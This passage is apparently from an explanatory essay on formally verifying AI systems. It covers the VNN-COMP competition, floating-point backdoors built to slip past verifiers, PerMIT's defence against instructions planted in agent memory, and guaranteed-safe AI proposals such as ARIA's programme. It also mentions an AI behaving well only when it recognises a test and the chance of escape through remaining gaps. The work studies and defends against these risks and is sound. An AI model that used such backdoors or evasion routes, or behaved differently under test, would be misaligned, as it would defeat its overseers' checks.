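For ε = 2, the same method puts y between −1 and 15, which doesn't prove the property, although no counterexample exists. The bound of −1 combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 6, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 10, and x₁ can't be both. One remedy is to split the region. The intervals give y ≥ 1 both when x₁ is between 6 and 8 and when it is between 8 and 10, so the property holds. Another is to keep formulas instead of intervals. Neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ is ever negative in this region, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₂ − 1, which is at least 3.

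Verification gets harder when a neuron's sum can be either positive or negative, because the neuron's output follows a different formula in each case. With 300 such neurons, there could be up to 2^300 combinations of cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Because the inputs are physical quantities, people could write properties that cover whole regions of the input space and have an obvious meaning. For example, the network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

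In 2017, Guy Katz and his colleagues checked ten such properties with a solver called Reluplex, which extended a standard method for solving linear inequalities so that it considered a neuron's two cases separately only when it had to. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The competition still includes problems on the ACAS Xu networks, but tools now get 116 seconds for each.

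Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams had taken part the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it calculates bounds from formulas and splits problems into smaller cases, running both steps on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which its developers had created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems solved.

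The 94% is a share of the problems set for the tools, not of everything people want to know about networks. The teams themselves supply most of the problems and vote on which ones count towards the main ranking. The largest network has 138 million weights, but it appears in only 18 problems, some of which allow just one pixel to change. The benchmark for transformers, the design used in large language models, has two networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. These networks classify about 60% of small photographs correctly, and the tools have to prove robustness only against changes of 1/255 of the brightness scale.

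Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, classified 57% of test images correctly. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN could prove the answer both correct and robust for only 35%.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, even though a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and NeuralSAT gave 94. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But when a tool reports that a property holds, it usually doesn't produce a proof that a small kernel could check, whereas Coq and Lean do. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

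A network can also meet its own specification while the vehicle it steers crashes. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a sister competition that tests networks as part of a moving system, where each decision affects the next input.

Among the 2026 problems, safeNLP comes closest to a rule about honesty. It is based on the requirement that a chatbot disclose that it isn't human when asked. The researchers used a language model to turn sentences into lists of 30 numbers, then trained a small network to recognise the ones that ask whether the chatbot is human. For each of these questions, they generated rewordings and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained them all. A tool has to prove that the network recognises every point in the box. A proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, the language model that produces the numbers, or what the chatbot replies.

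### Proved with exact numbers, run with rounded ones

Most of these tools analyze networks as if they calculated exactly, but real networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. The usual 32-bit format can't represent 2^24 + 1, so (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0 in that format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes an attack that exploits this difference. The researchers trained robust networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, then constructed images that the networks got wrong even though a verifier had declared them safe.

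Szász and colleagues went further and built networks that behave differently on different machines. They added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above and connected it to a backdoor, a hidden part that changes the network's answers. One such network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. All eight verifiers they tested missed a backdoor of this kind.

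Even with a fixed number format, the order of addition can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 512 ones, then adding 2^53, and then subtracting 2^53 gives 512. Starting with 2^53 instead gives 0, because each 1 is lost to rounding. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that the programmer doesn't control. All eight verifiers also missed a backdoor based on this sum. The backdoor didn't activate in any of the environments the researchers tried, but milder versions did.

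These networks were built to deceive, so they don't show how often rounding matters in ordinary ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested both kinds with a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. The certifier computes a limit L on how fast the winning class's lead over any other class can shrink as the input changes. An input is robust if that lead is larger than L × ε.

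For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no image that contradicted a certificate. He then altered the network for handwritten digits by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancelling this in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but the large numbers magnify rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search found that at least 24 of these certificates were false. For a similarly altered network that classifies photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

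Rounding may therefore be a minor risk for a company that trains its own network, but a company that gets its weights from an untrusted source can't rely on a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic. The certifier's proof was valid but relied on an incorrect model of the machine, as happened with the verified software that failed.

Murray corrects for rounding by calculating how far it could move the outputs anywhere in the region and requiring a correspondingly larger lead. He proved the theory in Coq, but the certifier that people run is a separate, unproved Python program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a different approach, which verifies the network as an ordinary program, usually in C. Szász and colleagues expect any practical method to need strong assumptions about the machine, for example that it always adds in the same order.

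Network size may not remain the main obstacle, since Murray notes that others have applied checks based on L to models with billions of weights. But such a check still establishes only local robustness, which is far from a proof that an agent makes good decisions.

### Proofs about the code around a model

As with the payment gate, a theorem about which tools an agent may use, and with what data, can leave out the model. Suppose the company wants to stop account numbers from web pages from reaching the payment tool without approval. Ordinary code can label each piece of data with its source and check the labels before every call. A proof about that code would cover every call the agent could attempt, but the agent would still decide which of the permitted payments to make.

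*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems of this type. CaMeL enforces permissions attached to data, but its developers left formal verification for later. FIDES has a formal model, with a proof that untrusted data can't influence protected decisions except in ways the policy allows. Strict rules can make an agent useless. In a test cited in *PerMIT*, CaMeL completed none of the tasks that required changing plans along the way.

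When an agent writes programs, the company can ask for a proof with each one. George Necula developed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it has an agreed safety property, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. For a script that sorts invoices, the property might be that it never writes outside the invoice folder. Proving this wouldn't show that the script sorts the invoices correctly. The agent has to find the proof, which is the hard part, while the company needs only a sound checker and an accurate model of the programming language.

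PerMIT itself protects an agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one session to the next. Without protection, a web page the agent reads today can plant an instruction that it follows weeks later. In PerMIT, the main agent never reads untrusted notes directly. A second model, which has no tools, searches them and returns only labels that stand for what it found. The main agent can see the content only after somebody has confirmed the exact text, and that can be the user, another model or both. Anything the user types counts as trusted. Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems:

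| Theorem | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action integrity | Every value passed to a sensitive tool is one the user typed, or one confirmed in exactly that form for that tool | How the agent combines these values, when and for what purpose |
| Reasoning integrity | If two runs differ only in untrusted content and the same things appear for confirmation, with the same decisions, the agent does the same in both | Whether the decisions to confirm are right |

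The gap in the first row matters for payments. If the user types "pay 50 to account A and 200 to account B", an agent that pays 200 to A and 50 to B satisfies action integrity, because the user typed all four values. The theorem also treats any value the user confirms as authorised, even a false account number.

Lean checked the proofs for the single-user case. The proofs assume that the software labels each source correctly, doesn't alter stored notes and displays them faithfully, and they cover only runs in which it follows the specified rules. In tests with Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that lie dormant in an agent's memory, Jiang and colleagues observed no successful attack when the agent's own model or a smaller one made the confirmations. This result is encouraging, but the tests measured decisions that the theorems leave open, and they don't guarantee that new attacks will fail.

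PerMIT also lets users share confirmations, so an item many people have approved needs no further check. The guarantee for shared items is probabilistic and depends on how often the approvers make mistakes and how many false identities an attacker controls.

### What no checker can do

People who doubt that AI can be verified usually cite Rice's theorem, from 1953. The theorem covers properties of what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

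The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every calculation, whether it will finish. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever pay out more than 250. For any calculation, we can write a program that carries it out and then pays out 300. This program pays out more than 250 if and only if the calculation finishes, so the checker could tell whether any calculation finishes, which Turing showed is impossible.

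The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct, as the seL4 and CompCert teams did. It also doesn't apply to the local robustness of a single network like those in the competition. Such a network always finishes, and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs, so trying them all would eventually settle the question. The theorem does apply to an agent that can write and run any program with unlimited time and memory.

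Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a further limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. He proves that for any sound proof system and any large enough n, the system can't prove this statement for any x:

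```
P(x)  and  K(x) > n
```

Suppose it could. A program could then go through all possible proofs until it found one of this form, and print the x it mentions. The program would need to contain only the rules of the proof system and the number n, so its length would grow only as fast as the number of digits in n. For large n, it would be shorter than n. But the proof's conclusion is that no program that short can print x.

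The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that K(x) > n, the statement that x has Kolmogorov complexity above n, is unprovable for large n. Adding P(x), the statement that x complies with the policy, therefore gives a combined statement that is unprovable whatever the policy is. A company needs to prove only that an output complies, not that it is complex.

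A simple policy refutes this. Let x contain a request of any length, followed by an amount from 0 to 255, and let the policy be that the amount is at most 250. Since 251 of the 256 amounts comply, this meets Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. But proving compliance takes one comparison, however complex the request is. Hasan also recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output. This would require a fixed checker to accept those proofs, which his conclusion would rule out for complex cases.

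Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, has a stronger case. He imagines a gatekeeper that reads each program an agent submits and looks for a certificate, a piece of finite evidence that a machine can check. He asks whether any system of certificates could cover all programs that obey a rule, or all that break it:

| Rule | Certificates for every program that breaks it? | Certificates for every program that obeys it? |
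|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program performs a forbidden action, the number of steps it takes to do so is a certificate of the violation, because anyone can run the program that far and check. But no finite run can show that a program will never perform a forbidden action. A finite run also can't settle whether a program will always answer, since a missing answer might only be late and later requests might go unanswered. Comparing a program's outputs for two different secrets may not settle whether it leaks information about them either. One output may stop while the other continues, and an observer can't tell whether the first has ended or is just slow.

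Pérez-Acle also shows that any sound rulebook of n bits misses some compliant program of about n bits. A time limit makes every rule checkable, but for some programs the checker needs nearly all the allowed time. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were rare and came mainly from programs designed to cause trouble. Their rarity offers little reassurance if an agent writes such programs deliberately, but the gatekeeper can refuse any program without a certificate, so the agent gains nothing by submitting one that nobody can classify.

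Pérez-Acle similarly argues that a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and excludes everything it must refuse, but doesn't have to classify every program. Coq's termination check works the same way and rejects some functions that would finish.

The company can also have its agent's programs built so that it never has to predict what they will do. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program is safe. Suppose the forbidden action is a payment of 300 and the program can reach the bank only through a payment gate with a limit of 250. The gate would block the payment whether or not the conjecture is true.

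## Could proofs guarantee that advanced AI is safe?

The payment gate keeps an agent's spending within a limit, however clever the agent is. Some researchers want to control advanced AI in the same way, by requiring a proof before any action that could do great harm. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible.

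### A world that runs only proved code

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as proof-carrying code, and industry worldwide would adopt hardware that runs only such code. A DNA synthesis machine would not print, and a drone would not take off, without a proof of safety. Chip factories would sell only processors with such checks built in. Someone trying to release an engineered virus would be stopped at several points. People would write the specifications with help from AI, but no AI system would be allowed to write the proof checker.

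The programs in this world would generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro think networks are good at learning but have no special advantage once training is over, so researchers could extract what a network has learned and turn it into code that a proof can cover. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that by "provable" he means the harm is "impossible according to the laws of physics".

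Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough, using Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that fits them. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a capable AI may find a way to do it. This is right for a machine that the axioms describe completely, although the proof might be too long for anyone to find. It does not extend to the machine's surroundings, where a missing proof may only mean that the axioms leave something out. For example, a particular bank may charge no fees even though nobody can derive that from the payment gate's code.

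### World model, safety specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a more general version. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors, as is Jeannette Wing, whose 1990 survey defined formal specification languages. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their sense, has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
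- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

This has the familiar form "system S, in environment E, satisfies property P", except that the property concerns what happens in the world as well as what the program outputs, and the guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

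Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone inadequate, because an AI system might recognise a test and behave well only during it, and because conditions change afterwards. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of models, but engineers reduced collapses without proving that any bridge could not fall.

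They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The opinions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models people have made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
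| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formulas for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated attacks based on inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
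| 6 | | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same search, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the chance of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

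Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. The Coq proof about the payment gate reaches level 9 with a level 3 specification. The proof needs a model of the machine but not of the agent. One system can mix levels, with a precise model of its sensors and a cruder model of the people around it.

### A controller for a power grid

Suppose an AI system balances a small power grid by charging and discharging batteries. The grid should run at 50 hertz. Its frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply and rises when they use less, and a large deviation can cause a blackout.

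A very simple world model has one variable, x, the deviation from 50 hertz in hundredths of a hertz. Each minute the controller changes it by u, and changes in demand and supply alter it by w:

```
world model:     x′ = x + u + w,   with |u| ≤ 20 and |w| ≤ 20
specification:   |x| ≤ 50 at every minute
```

A neural network proposes u. The verifier accepts the proposal only if |u| ≤ 20 and |x + u| ≤ 30. Otherwise, a simple backup controller moves the frequency up to 20 units towards 50 hertz. The main proof obligation is:

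```
|x + u| ≤ 30  ∧  |w| ≤ 20   ⇒   |x + u + w| ≤ 50
```

It holds because 30 + 20 = 50. The proof must also show that the backup controller always has a safe move. It does, because a correction of 20 reduces a deviation of at most 50 to at most 30. So if the grid starts within its limits, it stays there whatever the network proposes. A model of a real grid would also have to include power lines, weather, delays, faulty sensors and customer behaviour.

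Now suppose that a large power station could fail and make w equal to −60. If the model allows this at any time, no controller limited to corrections of 20 can meet the specification. The modellers can instead estimate that |w| ≤ 20 fails with a probability of at most ε in any minute. Dalrymple and colleagues give the resulting guarantee for n steps:

```
chance of meeting the specification for n minutes  ≥  (1 − ε)^n
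```

If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is 99.86% for a day but only about 59% for a year. A guarantee of 99.9% for a year would require the model to fail no more than about once in a thousand years, and no power grid has records going back that far. Engineers could calculate a figure from the failure rates of individual parts, but they would have to make assumptions about how those failures are related, because a storm can disable several power lines at once.

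Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier, but the risk over a year falls only if the engineers also correct the model when they learn it is wrong.

A direct proof may be impractical for a real grid with a neural controller. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes certificates instead. One type of certificate assigns a non-negative number to every state of the grid. Suppose this number is 0.001 at the start, is at least 1 in every blackout state, and on average never rises from one minute to the next. The chance of ever reaching a blackout is then at most 1 in 1,000, because a higher chance would push the average above its starting value. An AI system can search for suitable numbers, and the checker only has to confirm these conditions. If the certificate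 is itself a neural network, however, the limits on verifying neural networks also apply to checking the certificate.

### What ARIA set out to build and what it funds now

The £59 million programme belongs to ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published the original plan, *Safeguarded AI: constructing guaranteed safety*, in February 2024 (Dalrymple, 2024). As Ammann recounts, the aim was to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. ARIA (2024) divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications, and opened with a £3.5 million funding call for one of these areas.

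In November 2025, ARIA stopped the machine-learning work and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as saying that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He would probably have funded none of the applicants, because he thought many of the capabilities they planned to develop would soon exist anyway.

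Ammann, who succeeded him as director, writes in her revised plan of May 2026 that one reason for the wider change was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA writes on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the applications were meant to demonstrate a less risky way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. This would have helped only if dangerous models were not openly available in other ways, and ARIA says progress in AI has disproved this hypothesis. It therefore cancelled the planned second phase of projects on physical systems such as power grids.

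The programme now builds open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and let people review them. ARIA has also committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

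Researchers on an earlier project on pharmaceutical supply chains, which ARIA allowed to continue, have interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes. A guarantee would need to start from models like these, but they are not yet a guarantee.

ARIA did not cite the impossibility of guarantees as a reason for the change. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices before the programme ends in late 2027. But ARIA has postponed the most informative test of the original idea, in which an advanced AI system would run part of the physical world under a verified gatekeeper.

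### Networks too large to verify

Giving his personal views in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that even a small language model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular program for testing software against general properties, and supports formal verification as one method among several.

His objection is strong against any plan to prove theorems about a large network's weights, but neither proposal requires such proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues can leave the network unexplained and check only its proposed actions, as in the grid example. They argue that a world model may be much simpler than the system that acts in that world, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. But the rules that govern a hospital or an economy, unlike those of chess, are neither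 complete nor known.

Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so he expects people to keep using networks for them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference, gives an example that supports him. A physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but she cannot write down how she recognises her mother. The agenda treats this limit as a possible safety benefit, because the verified code would have fewer capabilities than the network it came from, but a company that wants those capabilities would have a reason to use the network.

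### Missing models of biology and people

Checking actions instead of weights makes the guarantee depend on the world model. Critics object that programs follow complete rules which people wrote, while nobody has a comparable set of rules for biology or human behaviour. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects in human bodies over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed measurements of each body's starting state. Hatfield-Dodds calls the DNA proposal a request for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

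One reply is that much narrower guarantees would still be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could use ordinary software to compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. People know how to verify that kind of software, and the proof would not require a model of the human body. But the theorem would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. A customer might also order two harmless-looking halves from different machines and join them, much as an agent could avoid a spending limit by using two accounts.

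The narrow version therefore answers the objection only for narrow aims. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI system that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Such verification would require the biological knowledge that critics say is missing.

Another reply is to model people conservatively. The world model can list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier can require the specification to hold in every case. The payment gate's proof treats the agent this way. However, the verifier may then have to reject useful actions. If a chatbot's answer must be harmless whatever the reader does with it, the verifier would have to reject instructions for sharpening a kitchen knife. A narrower list of behaviours would permit the answer, but somebody would have to justify leaving the others out.

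Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the specification forbids. An AI system's knowledge of the world could also be as hard for people to read as the rest of its network. The more cautious Singapore Consensus lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority because they could allow precise reasoning about an AI system's effects, but says that they "remain challenging to construct".

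### Errors in the world model

More broadly, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers ask directly which threats worry them and why.

Some proponents of verified world models make a similar concession. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes models written as programs whose rules a checker can compare with a formal description. The paper says that this shifts the source of error to the specification and to how the system perceives its surroundings. If a sensor reports 50 hertz when the grid is at 49, the controller can follow a perfect model and still cause a blackout. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of learned models, likewise concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a model is safe to use.

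Supporters reply that one can measure the error and include it in the guarantee. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a model together with a simplified version suitable for proofs, and correct both as they gain experience. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error from simplifying the model. On the grid, an error of at most 5 units per minute would only require the verifier to tighten its test from 30 to 25, provided the backup controller could make larger corrections.

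It is harder to know the world model's error in conditions that nobody has observed. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because powerful AI will create new situations. The same argument applies equally to ε, the estimated chance that the world model is wrong, if people estimate it from past data. They recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is failing and switching to a trustworthy backup if it is. This can work when conditions change slowly, but if a power station fails between two checks, the grid may already be outside its limits when the monitor detects the problem.

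Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes these explicit. This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, because regulators and other outsiders can then challenge them, but writing them down does not make them more likely to be true.

It is also hard to show that a proof describes the user's actual machine. A seller might publish a valid proof about one DNA synthesiser and deliver a different one. Tegmark and Omohundro propose devices that detect tampering and erase their secret keys, which would help once a trusted factory has built them. Ammann treats as unsolved the question of how to tie a proof to a particular system and have it accepted by people who did not produce it.

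### Cheap proofs and expensive models

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to remove the main obstacle, because finding a proof is a search problem and checking one is easy. If a proof is a string of 40 binary symbols, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates. If an AI system can split the task into two independent proofs of 20 symbols each, it has to search only about 2.1 million. In an online comment, Omohundro called the prospect of fast, cheap verified systems a "game changer".

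This forecast has largely held for software, where proofs have become easier to produce since 2023. But the two also thought the hard steps would be writing the code and proving it correct, whereas researchers on the Signal project spent most of their effort on the specifications. Easier proving would help even less with a DNA machine that has to recognise new pathogens, because the missing biological knowledge has to come from experiments.

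AI might eventually help with that too, by proposing models and designing experiments. Critics doubt it will do so in time, since an AI system able to supply the missing science might already be dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge a similar problem with one of their own methods, in which an AI system rewrites all its own knowledge as code. The system may need to reach AGI before it can do this, which some researchers think would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore also want separate AI tools that extract knowledge from a trained network.

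### Secure software without proved alignment

Some specialists in formal methods take a middle position. They use proofs to ensure that the software around an AI system meets its specification, but do not try to prove alignment, meaning that the system's aims match what people want. They treat verified software as one layer of protection among several, because a wrong specification or a leak through the hardware can still defeat it.

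Proofs could help strengthen software that people would rely on to control AI, such as SSH. They could also help confine an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only by submitting programs with proofs that they meet a specification people have chosen. Supporters of this approach don't claim that it would contain a superintelligence forever. They are betting that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes able to escape through the remaining gaps.

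Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but warns that this is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Even if a company offers an AI system only as a tool that answers questions, a customer could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and feeding the answer to a robot. A proof that the tool's server is secure would not prevent this. A verified gate on the robot's actions might prevent harm, but only the kinds of harm that somebody has specified.

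### Disagreements about facts and aims

Research could settle some of these disputes. If ordinary code extracted from networks matched the networks' performance on difficult tasks, Hatfield-Dodds would be wrong about competition. If a verified controller ran a real grid for years and its world model failed no more often than predicted, the case for guarantees in engineering would be much stronger, though this would still be weak evidence about models of human behaviour. The order in which AI acquires different abilities is also a factual question, but people may learn the answer too late to change their plans.

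People also disagree about what a proof is for. Tegmark wants protection against a superintelligent opponent, so he would not accept even a small chance of failure if the opponent can search for that failure. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a risk limit set by society, like those for aircraft and nuclear power stations. Ammann's plan includes research on how people who disagree about acceptable risk could agree on a specification. People who hold the middle position already consider a verified SSH server a success because it makes an attack harder, while Tegmark and Omohundro would see it as an early step.

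Not everyone who shares Tegmark's fears thinks AI must be provably safe. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, answers "No". It holds that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, since people might be wrong about how the real world works. Fetzer made much the same point about ordinary programs. Dalrymple and colleagues can accept this point and still want a proof, because they promise a guarantee relative to a world model. Tegmark and Omohundro need a stronger guarantee, since they want safeguards that even a superintelligent opponent could not get past.
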